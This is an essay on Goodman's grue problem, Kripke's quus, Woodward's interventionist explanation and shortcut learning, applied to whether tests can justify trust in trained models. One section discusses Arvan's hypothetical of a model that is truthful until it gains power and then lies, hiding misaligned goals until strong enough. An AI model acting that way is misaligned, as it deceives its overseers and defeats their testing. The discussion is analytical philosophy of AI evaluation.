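Goodman's own solution, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), appealed to the history of our language. People have projected "green" successfully and often, which makes it what he called entrenched, while nobody has projected "grue". When two generalisations fit the evidence but conflict, we should keep the one with the better-entrenched terms. He thought no deeper justification was available or necessary. According to Speaks, Goodman held that rules of deduction are justified by their agreement with the deductions we accept, and that rules of induction are justified in the same way.

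Entrenchment describes our practice well, but it is hard to see why the history of a word should affect the colour of a stone. It also helps little in working out which rule a trained network acquired, because no human language may have a word for that rule.

In his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine argued that we expect a property to carry over to new cases when it belongs to a kind of similar things. We are born with a sense of which things are similar, and natural selection shaped it, because animals that generalised badly tended to die before breeding. Ebtekar and colleagues show that this explanation needs a further assumption. They imagine a population of creatures, each born computing some function in arithmetic modulo 19. Each day the creatures receive one number, and those that return that number survive. After 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those numbers correctly,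 but if every function was equally common in the original population, only one survivor in nineteen will get a new number right. Selection produces good generalisers only if simple functions were more common to begin with, as they may well have been in chemistry. In any case, a neural network doesn't have our evolved sense of similarity. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has suggested that some of its strange-looking errors come from features that predict well but that people can't perceive.

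David Lewis argued in the 1980s that the difference between green and grue lies in the world. In his account, some properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and others are less natural the longer the definition they need in terms of these. Green isn't perfectly natural, but it is far more natural than grue. This avoids making induction depend on our vocabulary, but it doesn't tell us how to recognise the natural properties. Software raises a further difficulty because a computer, unlike an emerald, can respond to the date. "Works until day thirty" looks about as unnatural as grue, yet it is the true description of a trial program that a programmer wrote to stop after thirty days.

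Scientists more often appeal to simplicity. "Green" seems simpler to us than "green before T, otherwise blue", but speakers of the other language would find "grue" simpler. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that this matters less than it seems. Someone who has only "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" once and use the word from then on, so changing the vocabulary makes descriptions longer by at most a fixed amount or a fixed factor. As learning problems grow, that extra length becomes insignificant beside the length of the hypotheses, so he calls grue a "small-n effect". He doesn't claim to have solved the riddle. He thinks that explaining why "green" fits the structure of the world better than "grue" requires studying the world, and that analysing language won't be enough.

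His result limits how much longer a description can become when we change languages. That limit is less reassuring when the worry is a single exception inside a very large rule. Dangerous behaviour may need only one extra condition, and a model with billions of parameters has plenty of room for that.

*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) starts from an even more general trick. Gather all the laws of a theory into one quantity, Ξ, which is zero exactly when they all hold. Any theory, however bizarre, then becomes "Ξ = 0", and no theory could be shorter. Scorzato answers that a theory must also list the quantities that people can measure directly, meaning that they can get a central value with an error bar around it. The laws can always be rewritten in terms of Ξ, but Ξ may not be measurable in this way. He therefore defines a theory's complexity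 by its shortest formulation among those that preserve its measurements. This may well explain why scientists dismiss grue. However, a hospital deciding whether to trust a classifier needs to know whether it will succeed in future, and Scorzato explicitly declines to show that theories with low complexity are likelier to do so, since that would mean solving Hume's problem.

Ebtekar and colleagues replace simplicity with accessibility, an idea they take from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Any preference among rules counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, so they ask how much someone would have to add to what they already know to specify a rule. Specifying the text of *Hamlet* takes the whole play for a person with no books, but only a short command for a person with internet access. In the example with nineteen numbers, anyone could write a program that settles on f₁ after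 seeing only f(4) = 4. Nobody could pick out f₂ before seeing all three observations, because that requires writing the equivalent of 4, 8 and 11 into the program. A rule can therefore be called gerrymandered, in a fairly exact sense, when specifying it takes about as much information as specifying the cases it fits.

They also prove a theorem about an ideal predictor, M^q, which runs every possible program with access to the background information *q* and gives shorter programs more weight. Let L be a predictor's loss on the data *x*, which is large when it gave a low probability to what actually happened. For any rival predictor μ_p with code *p*,

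L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + a constant

where MI^q(p : x) is the information that the rival's code contains about the data beyond what is already in *q*. So a rival can do much better only by having part of the answer built in, and no procedure can reliably create such information out of nothing. M^q is impossible to compute, but Ebtekar and colleagues regard it as the standard that good learners approach.

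The guarantee is relative. M^q may still predict badly, as they acknowledge, and the theorem shows only that no method available to us would do much better. The best available forecast isn't always good enough to justify trust. Accessibility can also favour the wrong rule. A language model was trained on vast amounts of text about dates, tests and computer security, so adding "unless this is a test" to a rule may take a much shorter description for the model than for a program that had to define a test from scratch.

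### Facts about the case at hand

John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general principle separates good inductions from bad ones. On his "material" theory, whether an induction is good depends on facts about its particular subject. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, we can safely conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element are generally alike in such properties. The same inference about wax would be poor, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. The two inferences have the same form and differ only in the facts behind them. Those facts rest on earlier inductions, which need facts of their own, and critics object that this leads to a regress. Norton replies that inductions support one another in a network that doesn't need a first induction.

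Neth gives a reason of this local sort for preferring green to grue. Suppose there are three emeralds, and the first counts as grue if it is green, but the later two count as grue if they are blue. Giving equal probability to each possible number of grue emeralds makes the sequence green-blue-blue three times as likely as blue-blue-green, although both contain one green emerald and two blue ones. That would make sense if the colours depended on the order in which we looked. But if we draw the emeralds at random and their colours don't depend on when we observe them, the order shouldn't matter. This reason doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary. Neth doesn't think it settles the matter, because someone could regard these assumptions as one more subjective starting point. But we have a lot of evidence about minerals, and none of it suggests that observing them affects their colour.

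Roberts argues that we need to know very little about a new case before we apply an old pattern to it. If most Swedes are socialists and Petersen is a Swede, we may reasonably think that Petersen is probably a socialist, as long as we know nothing that sets him apart. Learning that he belongs to the Stockholm Ayn Rand Society would defeat the inference. Stricter philosophers say that we also need to know that Petersen came to our attention through a random process. Roberts rejects this requirement, arguing that it is reasonable to scratch a strange cat behind the ears if most cats like it. For AI systems, the two views often agree in practice. The fourth hospital knows that its scanners and patients differ from those in the test, so the inference is in some doubt even by Roberts's standard. The disagreement matters more when nobody knows of any difference. A person can usually withdraw from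 a bad-tempered cat, but a hospital may not discover a systematic error until it has sent patients home, which seems a good reason to follow the stricter rule.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), applied the riddle to the rules that people follow. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum you have done fits both rules. The sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus, and that the right answer is now 125 and not 5.

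Goodman's problem is about what to predict, whereas Kripke's is about whether there is any fact to be right about. Kripke argued that being disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57 doesn't make that answer correct, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and their dispositions don't determine which answers are the mistakes.

Part of this problem goes away with a trained network. Its weights are fixed numbers, and anyone with a copy can enter "68 + 57" and see what comes out. So there is a fact about what the network would do with each input, even if there are too many inputs to try. This makes any particular rival rule easy to check once somebody has thought of it. For example, testers can find out whether a network adds or quadds by giving it some numbers above 57. But they can't check all the rivals at once, and they can't check one that depends on conditions they can't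 produce. They also can't tell from the outputs alone whether a wrong answer is a slip in applying the rule for addition or a correct application of some other rule.

### Can testing show that a language model is aligned?

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, uses these puzzles to argue that testing can't show that a model is aligned, meaning that its behaviour accords with human values. He published the argument in the journal *AI & Society* and summarised it in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He argues that a language model could learn an effectively infinite number of functions, because users can write any prompt and place the model in any situation. Researchers can watch the model's behaviour or study its internal workings, but either way their evidence comes from a tiny fraction of those situations. For example, nobody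 has tested a model that really had power over humanity.

Arvan then compares two functions a model might have learned: telling humans the truth, and telling them the truth only until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lying. All the evidence from before that date fits both functions equally well, so he concludes that no research could have told them apart in time. No model took power on that date, but the argument works just as well with a later one. In the journal article, he also argues that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because the misaligned functions that fit the evidence always vastly outnumber the aligned ones.

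Arvan is right that no finite set of tests logically excludes every dangerous rule. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar result but draws the more careful conclusion that behavioural tests can't identify a model's underlying alignment, though they do put bounds on its behaviour in the conditions tested.

The step from the number of functions to their probability is much weaker. It works only if each function that fits the evidence is about equally likely, which is the assumption in the first row of Neth's table. On that assumption, nobody can learn anything from experience, about AI or about emeralds. Both groups of functions are also infinite. "Tell the truth until midnight, then tell it in shorter sentences" fits the evidence too, as do endless other harmless variations. To say which group is more probable, we need a way to weight the functions, which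 counting doesn't provide. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such arguments to a favourite creationist one, which counts the possible proteins, notes that hardly any of them work, and concludes that life must have had a designer. The comparison is apt because neither natural selection nor training picks from the possibilities at random.

Arvan needs a premise that applies to language models and not to everything else, because his argument would otherwise rule out trust in bridges and people too. The same load tests fit "this bridge carries lorries" and "this bridge carries lorries until midnight on New Year's Eve". A friend's past kindness fits both "be kind" and "be kind until next Tuesday". The same problem applies to Arvan's view that we can get adequate behaviour from AI the way we get it from human beings, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct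 and deter bad. We rely on deterrence because it has worked before, and that record also fits the rule "people are deterred until next Tuesday".

Background knowledge could give us a reason to prefer one rule over another. Besides having seen lorries cross a bridge safely, engineers know that corrosion, fatigue and overloading weaken steel, and that the date itself has no effect. So they can dismiss the New Year's Eve rule without testing it, and can predict real failures that no test has yet produced. With people, we rely on a shared biology, our knowledge of our own motives and a long record of how others have behaved. Many rulers governed decently until nobody could remove them, so we have an independent reason to think that "honest until powerful" could describe a politician and isn't just an arbitrary rule. Constitutions limit power partly for this reason.

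We have some knowledge of this kind about trained networks. A network with fixed weights computes the same function of its input every day, so the date can affect its behaviour only if the input reveals it. An X-ray classifier that receives only an undated image can't directly follow a rule about New Year's Eve, but a chatbot often can, because many developers include the date in its instructions. There is also some evidence that networks tend to compute simple functions. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that a wide network with random weights is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. They add that nobody yet knows whether this tendency extends to short programs in general, or what it implies for practical training methods.

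We know far less about neural networks than engineers know about steel. No theory predicts which untested prompts will make a model misbehave, and training the same design twice can produce two models with equal test scores that behave differently under new conditions. In Norton's terms, "language model" is currently more like "wax" than "bismuth". Good test results are therefore rather weak evidence about how another model will behave, or how the same model will behave under very different conditions.

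The objection about bridges defeats Arvan's argument as a proof, but a more modest argument still stands. Most of the rival rules he counts are as arbitrary as the New Year's Eve bridge, and nobody needs to test for them, but a few are worth taking seriously. Arvan points out that a model with misaligned goals would do best to hide them until it was strong enough to act. If training can produce such goals, there is a reason why a model's behaviour might be "safe until powerful" and then change, as there is with politicians. We need experiments to find out whether training does produce them, because we can't settle that by philosophical argument.

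Developers can test some of these more serious rival rules directly. If they suspect a model responds to the date, they can change the date in its instructions and leave everything else alone. They can translate a harmful request into another language or put it into code. But they can't safely give a model real control of a power grid to see what it does. They have to build an imitation, and then they need reasons to think the model would treat the real grid the same way.

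## When a rule of limited range still explains

Any rule that testers infer from their results has a limited range, because they tried only some conditions. Whether such a rule can explain anything depends on what an explanation needs. According to *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I* (Woodward and Hitchcock, 2003), the dominant view in the second half of the twentieth century was that every successful explanation appeals to a law of nature. In Carl Hempel's version, the best known, explaining an event means deducing it from a law and a description of the circumstances, which shows that the event was to be expected.

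A law had to hold without exception, and it couldn't mention particular places, times or objects. "All copper conducts electricity" looks like a law. "Every coin in my pocket is silver" may also hold without exception, but only by accident, and it doesn't explain why any of the coins is silver. On this view, every general truth was either a law or an accident that explained nothing.

Biology and economics don't fit this scheme. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each gene of a pair has an even chance of getting into a sperm or egg. Biologists use the law constantly to explain inheritance, but it has exceptions, such as a gene in house mice that causes taillessness and gets into more than its share of sperm. Economists explain prices by assuming that people choose whatever best serves their interests. This assumption works better for firms than for individual consumers, and it doesn't easily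 explain why people vote.

Defenders of the older view could reply that behind each of these rules is a true law that includes all the exceptions. But as Strevens (2012) notes in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, scientists have little chance of ever stating such a law correctly if it is extremely long and convoluted. Physics has the same problem. Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism break down at very small scales, and physicists explained a great deal with them before anyone knew that.

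### Intervention and invariance

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), James Woodward argues that to explain something is to show how it would have been different if certain conditions had been different. A rule can do this without being a law, if it would still hold when somebody changed those conditions.

The kind of change matters. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but only because low air pressure causes both. Suppose an experimenter uses a random number generator to choose a high or low reading and nails the needle there. The readings are then no longer related to storms. Fixing the needle in this way is an intervention, a change to one factor that affects the outcome, if at all, only through that factor.

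Woodward gives four conditions that an intervention on a factor X must meet to test whether X affects an outcome Y. In a drug trial, X is whether a patient gets the drug and Y is whether the patient recovers.

- The intervention alone is responsible for the new value of X.
- The rule under test predicts that this change in X will change Y.
- The intervention affects Y only through X. A trial breaks this condition if patients who know they are getting the drug recover because they feel hopeful.
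- The intervention isn't correlated with other causes of Y. A trial breaks this condition if the healthier patients get the drug.

These conditions use the idea of cause, so they can't define causation from scratch. But none of them requires us to assume that X causes Y, so we can use an experiment to find out whether it does. An intervention doesn't need a person, since a natural event can meet all four conditions.

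Woodward calls a rule invariant if it still holds under at least some interventions on the factors it mentions. This is the minimum a rule needs to explain anything. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. If someone heats gas in a sealed rigid container until its absolute temperature is 10% higher, the pressure rises by 10%. We can use the same law to work out what the pressure would have been at any other moderate temperature. The law fails at very high pressures, but it still explains the pressure in this container.

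"Every coin in my pocket is silver" is below the threshold, because putting a copper coin in the pocket doesn't turn it into silver. The claim would still be true after many other changes, such as a change in the weather in Paris, but the same is true of almost any claim. Woodward therefore requires a claim to remain true under changes to the factors it mentions. A rule without exceptions can also fail to explain. No man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, because he wouldn't become pregnant without them.

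A rule below the threshold can still warrant trust, as a barometer does for a sailor, but only while the arrangement behind the rule lasts. Acting on the rule may change that arrangement. In many Western countries from the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century, unemployment was low when inflation was high, a pattern called the Phillips curve. Some economists concluded that governments could create jobs by raising inflation. Robert Lucas objected that the pattern wouldn't survive such an intervention, however well it fitted a century of records, because unemployment would return to its old level once people came to expect the higher prices.

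### Shallow and deep explanations

Above the threshold, invariance comes in degrees. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, illustrate this with a formula for the height Y of a plant that receives an amount X₁ of water and X₂ of fertiliser:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here a₁ and a₂ are fixed numbers and U covers everything left out. If a₁ is 2 centimetres per litre, a plant that got three more litres would have grown about 6 centimetres taller. The formula is not a law of nature, since it fails if the gardener pours on all the water on the last day of the season or uses a hose strong enough to damage the plant. But it explains a plant's height to some extent, because within limits, changing the amount of water changes the height as the formula predicts.

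A formula with a separate term for each week's water would hold under more ways of watering, and a theory of how plant cells grow would hold under even more. Hitchcock and Woodward call an explanation deeper when its rule is invariant under a wider range of interventions. Often the deeper rule includes a variable for something that the shallower one holds constant. Galileo's law for the distance *h* that an object falls in time *t* is h = at², where *a* is 4.9 metres per second squared. Newton's theory gives *a* as GM/(2R²), where M and R are the planet's mass and radius and G is a constant. We can therefore use Newton's version for other planets too, for example to work out how long the same fall would take on Mars (about 1.6 times as long as on Earth).

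A rule doesn't become deeper by covering more kinds of thing. Joining Galileo's law to the gas law with an "and" would give a rule that covers gases as well as falling stones, but it would explain a stone's fall no better than Galileo's law alone.

In 1944, the economist Trygve Haavelmo described a shallow rule that closely resembles the results of testing an AI system. Someone tests a car on a flat, dry road and records its top speed at each position of the accelerator pedal. The resulting table may be very accurate, and good enough for driving at a chosen speed. But it doesn't show how the car works, and it could fail if any part of the engine changed. Woodward agrees that the table is shallow but still counts it as explanatory, because on that road the position of the pedal explains why the car is going at a particular speed.

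### Hooke's law and its limit

By Hooke's law, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far it is stretched: F = −kx, where *x* is the stretch and *k* is the spring's stiffness. The law holds only up to a point. A spring stretched past its elastic limit stays deformed when released.

A steel spring with 20 coils, made of wire 2 millimetres thick and wound 20 millimetres across, has a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre. At a stretch of 3 centimetres it therefore pulls back with 30 newtons, and at 4 centimetres it would have pulled back with 40. So Hooke's law explains the force at 3 centimetres, even though it fails at 20 centimetres.

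Physicists can also explain why the law holds and why it eventually fails. Each atom in the steel sits where its energy U is lowest. For a small displacement *s*, the energy is close to U(0) + ½U″(0)s², which gives a force of −U″(0)s, proportional to the displacement. Under enough stress, layers of atoms slip past one another and don't slip back. In a typical spring steel this happens at roughly 600 million newtons per square metre. A force F on a coiled wire of thickness *d* and coil diameter D produces a stress of about 8FD/πd³. The stress reaches that level at a force of 94 newtons, or a stretch of 9.4 centimetres.

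An engineer can work this out before anyone has stretched the spring. Suppose the manufacturer tested it only up to 5 centimetres because the ruler was that long. That limit comes from the testing, not from the mechanism that sets the range at 9.4 centimetres.

Woodward points out that Hooke's law can also fail at a small stretch if someone heats, cuts or bends the spring while pulling it. He sees the difference between this law and Maxwell's equations as one of degree. Hooke's law would explain a spring's behaviour just as well even if no other spring in the universe followed it with the same *k*.

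### Two rules that agree throughout the tested range

Hooke's law for this spring has a rival, the "ruler rule", under which the force is 1,000 newtons per metre times the stretch up to 5 centimetres, and zero beyond that. Both rules give the right force for every stretch the manufacturer tried, and for every stretch in between. Both also hold under any intervention that keeps the stretch below 5 centimetres, so invariance within the tested range can't show which rule is sound and which is gerrymandered. The problem of grue has the same form, with a date as the cutoff instead of a length.

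Hitchcock and Woodward deal with a related case. They alter Galileo's law by adding a product of brackets, in the same way as the arithmetic example in the previous section:

h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = at²

The altered law gives the right fall time from each of the listed heights h₀ to hₙ, but the wrong time from the heights between them. They deny that it explains anything, and require a rule to hold for all values close to the actual one. This requirement excludes rules that are right only at scattered points, which a tester could also expose by trying the points in between. It doesn't exclude the ruler rule for a spring stretched to 3 centimetres, because that rule is correct for every stretch near 3 centimetres.

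Anyone who asks why the spring pulls with 30 newtons, and what it would have done at 2 or 4 centimetres, gets the same correct answers from the ruler rule as from Hooke's law. The ruler rule is false only for stretches that nobody has made. It becomes dangerous when someone hangs a 70-newton weight on the spring, expecting either no resistance or the usual resistance. Gerrymandering is therefore a greater threat to trust outside the tested range than to explanation inside it. Hooke's law is invariant over a wider range than the ruler rule, but no test below 5 centimetres can show that.

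### Reasons for a boundary

One sign of a sound rule is that someone can specify its boundary without consulting the test records. With a longer ruler, the manufacturer would have set a different boundary for the ruler rule, but the spring would have behaved the same.

These two cases suggest that stating a rule's boundary adds to an explanation when it comes with some account of what happens on the other side, and that the boundary alone isn't enough. Physicists expect Einstein's theory of gravity to fail below a tiny distance called the Planck length. Woodward argues that writing "above the Planck length" into the theory would make it no better at explaining why the sun bends starlight, because the only information this adds is that the theory fails below that length. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) gives an example in which stating a condition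 does improve an explanation. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" becomes more informative when a doctor adds that the cholesterol must be of the low-density kind. Both claims apply to the same patients, but from the second we also learn that the same amount of high-density cholesterol would have been largely harmless. The paper calls this virtue guidance, and distinguishes it from breadth, which is holding in more circumstances.

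A mechanism can provide such an account. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, defines one as a set of parts that each follow invariant rules and that someone could in principle change one at a time. This helps with the ruler rule because an engineer can twist a piece of the same wire until it deforms, and learn where the spring will fail without overstretching it. A sceptic could invent a ruler rule for steel too, but people have tested steel far more often, and under far more conditions, than this spring.

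The choice of factors matters too, because a made-up term can hide an odd boundary, as "grue" does. If "ruler stretch" means the ordinary stretch up to 5 centimetres and zero beyond that, the ruler rule has the same simple form as Hooke's law. Woodward's definition of an intervention excludes some badly chosen factors, since it requires that a factor can be changed while the thing itself stays the same thing. "Which animal it is" doesn't qualify, because nobody can turn a raven into a kitten. But Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that Woodward's approach puts too few constraints on which factors an explanation may use, and so can't show why a biologist's explanation is sometimes better than a physicist's. Its constraints don't exclude "ruler stretch" either. To rule it out, we need knowledge from outside the theory of explanation,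 in this case that nothing in the metal changes at 5 centimetres.

### Imbert's objection

Cyrille Imbert rejects the idea that a wider range of invariance makes an explanation deeper. In *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability* (2013), he compares two explanations of Kepler's second law, that the line from a planet to the sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

Let **r** be the planet's position measured from the sun, **p** its momentum and *m* its mass. The line from the sun to the planet sweeps out area at the rate |**L**|/2*m*, where **L** = **r** × **p** is the angular momentum. It therefore sweeps out equal areas in equal times only if |**L**| stays constant. A force **F** changes **L** at the rate **r** × **F**, which is zero when the force points along the line to the sun, as gravity does.

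One explanation of why a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times uses all of Newton's second law, including the exact acceleration that a given force produces. With it we can also calculate how the areas would change if another body pulled the planet sideways. The second explanation, which Newton drew as a series of triangles, assumes only that whatever changes the planet's momentum acts along the line to the sun, however strongly. We can use each explanation to answer some questions that we can't answer with the other, so by Woodward's measure neither is deeper. Imbert prefers the second because it leaves out everything irrelevant to the equal areas. He thinks an explanation is deeper if it covers more circumstances in which the fact it explains *would still* have been true.

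Imbert admits that his measure can't work alone, since the best explanation of any fact would then be the fact itself. He also accepts that widely invariant rules are more useful for control, such as steering a car in varied conditions. But he seems right that being able to answer questions about other cases doesn't always add to our understanding of the case at hand. An explanation of one X-ray's label needs to include whatever made a difference to that label, but it doesn't have to cover everything the classifier might do on other inputs.

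### Robustness in machine learning

A hospital that is about to replace its scanners wants the answer to a would-still question: would the classifier still be right about 95% of the time? Freiesleben and Grote use Woodward's idea of intervention to define robustness in these terms. A claim of robustness has to specify four things. The *target* is what should stay stable, such as accuracy, and the *modifier* is what changes, such as the scanner. The *domain* is the set of changes under consideration, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D, with tolerance α, if

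d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every *m* in D

where *d* measures the difference between two values of the target, and do(M = m) means that someone sets the modifier to *m*, as opposed to merely finding it there.

Suppose the classifier is 95% accurate on scanner A, and switching scanners lowers this to 94% on B and 88% on C. With a tolerance of two percentage points, its accuracy is robust over A and B but not over all three. The failure on C counts even if the hospital rarely uses that scanner, in which case it would barely affect the average. A held-out test doesn't measure robustness, because it uses whatever mixture of scanners is in the data. In a position paper on trustworthy AI, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish accuracy on observed data from "interventional accuracy", which is accuracy after a specified change to the process that produces the data.

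The domain in this definition corresponds to the range over which Woodward's rules are invariant, so the definition has the same problem as the ruler rule. Freiesleben and Grote leave the choice of domain to the user. A developer can choose only the scanners the company owned, and the claim of robustness will be true, but that claim alone gives a hospital with scanner D no reason for confidence.

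Robustness also differs from explanation, because stability is sometimes a fault. A program that labelled every X-ray "no COVID-19" would give perfectly stable answers. Freiesleben and Grote mention a case involving saliency maps, pictures that are supposed to show which parts of an image a model relied on. Some of these maps stayed much the same when researchers changed the model, which suggests that they contained little information about it. Binkyte and colleagues require an explainable model's output to stay the same under irrelevant changes and respond predictably to relevant ones. This is close to Woodward's requirement that an explanation identify what the output depends on.

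### "This model answers correctly on inputs of kind K"

Suppose the classifier has labelled one patient's X-ray correctly, and someone tries to explain this by saying that it labels images of kind K correctly. Whether that explains the correct label depends on what K is and on what needs explaining.

If K means "images from the test distribution", the claim only summarises a score. Copying an image into the test folder wouldn't make a wrong label right. The score may still be an excellent reason to expect a correct label for the next patient from the same source. Hempel's followers might count it as a weak statistical explanation, because it shows that a correct label was likely. But it doesn't identify anything that made the label right rather than wrong.

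If K means "images from scanner A", the claim could explain why the label was correct. To test this, a hospital could X-ray the same patients on scanners A and B, in random order. If the labels were usually right on A and wrong on B, using scanner A would be part of the reason this patient's label was right. "Images from the first hospital" would be a worse choice for K, because moving a patient to another hospital changes the scanner, the staff and the patient's position at once, and nobody could tell which of these mattered.

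Someone may instead want to know why the classifier answered "COVID-19" and not "no COVID-19". Explaining that takes a rule about how its answers vary *within* K. Researchers could edit cloudy patches out of the lungs in the image and see whether the label changes. The editing itself might leave traces that the classifier responds to, which would break Woodward's third condition, so they would also need to make edits of the same size elsewhere in the image. Freiesleben and Grote describe a related check on a model that predicts acute kidney failure up to 48 hours ahead. The investigators altered the weight given to various diagnostic markers to see whether the predictions depended on medically meaningful information. If the classifier's label follows the cloudy patches, then the patches explain the label about as deeply as water explains the height of a plant.

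Suppose a hospital sends its sickest patients to a ward where the scanner prints a mark on each film, and the classifier responds to the mark. The disease then affects the label through the choice of ward, and the classifier would have given a patient a different label if that patient had been healthy. This counts as an explanation on Woodward's account, but a very fragile one, because it fails if the hospital moves the scanner.

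Interventions are much easier when the correct answer depends only on the text of a question. Suppose a language model adds correctly whenever both numbers have at most three digits. Asked for 68 + 57, it answers 125. Anyone can change the 57 to 58 and see the answer become 126. So the claim that the model adds correctly on numbers of up to three digits explains why it answered 125 and not 126, because the question contained 68 and 57 and the model's answers follow the sum in this range. The explanation is as shallow as Haavelmo's table of pedal positions, because it leaves out how the model gets from the question to the answer.

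This explanation holds whether the model's real limit is three digits or thirty. Woodward argues that to explain a case with a rule, we need to know that the case falls within the rule's range, but not exactly where the range ends. Trusting the model with a new case requires more. Someone who wants the sum of two seven-digit numbers has to know beforehand whether those numbers are within the range. If three digits is only where the testers stopped, the user can't tell from the claim, and needs either a test on longer numbers or some knowledge of how the model adds.

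## How trained models come to rely on shortcuts

Suppose a developer wants a program that tells cows from camels in photographs. In the training and test images, the background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches the label 95% of the time. The animal's shape gives the right label 90% of the time, in these images and everywhere else, because some animals are far away or partly hidden. The background is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but not under other conditions of interest. Two possible models would score as follows:

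| What the model uses | Held-out test | Background random | Background reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Shape only | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the last column, 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass. A developer who has only the held-out test will choose the background model, and a larger test from the same source would make that choice more certain.

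Using both features is no more accurate than using the background alone, at least if their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 images, both features are right in about 855, only the background in about 95, only the shape in about 45, and neither in about 5. When the two disagree, the background is right about twice as often as the shape, so the most accurate rule for these images always follows the background. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves a general version of this for a simple linear model. In that model, each feature's weight for or against a label is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where *p* is how often the feature matches the label in training. The background's weight is 2.94 and the shape's is 2.20, so the model follows the background whenever they disagree.

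### Why training favours easy features

In this example the model relies on the shortcut because it is the better predictor on the data available. But networks also learn shortcuts when another feature predicts the label perfectly. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network on 800 artificial images of a small red square. The square's brightness always determined the label, and the background's brightness matched the label in 98% of images. The network scored 97.5% on held-out images from the same source. On images where the background carried no information, it scored 51.1%, about the same as guessing.

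When several features predict the label, a network tends to learn the one that is easiest to fit, which researchers call simplicity bias. Delzer and Bender found that networks relied less on a shortcut that was harder to recognise. In a task about blond hair, the shortcut was the person's gender, which a network has to piece together from details such as beards, make-up and chin shape. Accuracy averaged 72.7% across the four combinations of gender and hair colour. The comparison between tasks is only suggestive, because they differ in other ways too.

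One cause of the bias is gradient starvation. Training adjusts a model in proportion to its errors. With the usual loss function, each image pushes on the model's output with a strength of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right label. This strength is about 0.5 at the start, but once the background has raised *p* to 0.99, an image with the usual background pushes with a strength of only 0.01. Such an image then does little to make the network use the red square, even though the square is in it. The few images with a misleading background still push strongly, but a large network can memorise them one by one. Delzer and Bender's network labelled all 800 training images correctly, including the 16 with a misleading background, but got nearly all new images of that kind wrong.

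Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured this effect in a program that flags toxic comments. Examples that fitted the shortcut soon had almost no influence on training, while the exceptions had a strong influence at first that faded later.

A network's reliance on a shortcut can change during training. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label. The networks learned colour first and only later came to rely mainly on the digit itself. Adding random noise to the images increased the reliance on colour, while using smaller batches, so that each adjustment averaged over fewer examples, reduced it. The paper's mathematical explanation assumes that the network already contains separate parts for colour and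 for the digit, which may not be true of networks in general.

### From horses to hospitals

In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from the people watching him. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues grouped many similar cases from machine learning under the name "shortcut learning". They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

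A 2018 study of chest X-rays by John Zech and colleagues became a standard example. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on images from the US National Institutes of Health and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The chance that a network would score a patient with pneumonia higher than one without was 0.93 on held-out images from these two sources, but 0.82 on images from hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, and a network could tell the two sources apart more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients from the two sources by hospital alone would have scored 0.86 on the same measure.

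In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined neural networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Developers had often taken images of infected patients from one collection and images of other patients from another, so any feature that distinguished the collections also predicted the label. The networks' area under the ROC curve was above 0.99 on held-out images but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. Maps of the pixels that influenced the predictions often highlighted lettering on the X-ray or the position of the shoulders.

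Delzer and Bender reproduced the problem under controlled conditions with microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals whose slides differ in tint. They arranged the data so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. The network scored 99.0% on held-out images with this arrangement. When both hospitals contributed equal amounts of healthy and cancerous tissue, its score fell to 55.3%.

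### Shortcuts that people can't see

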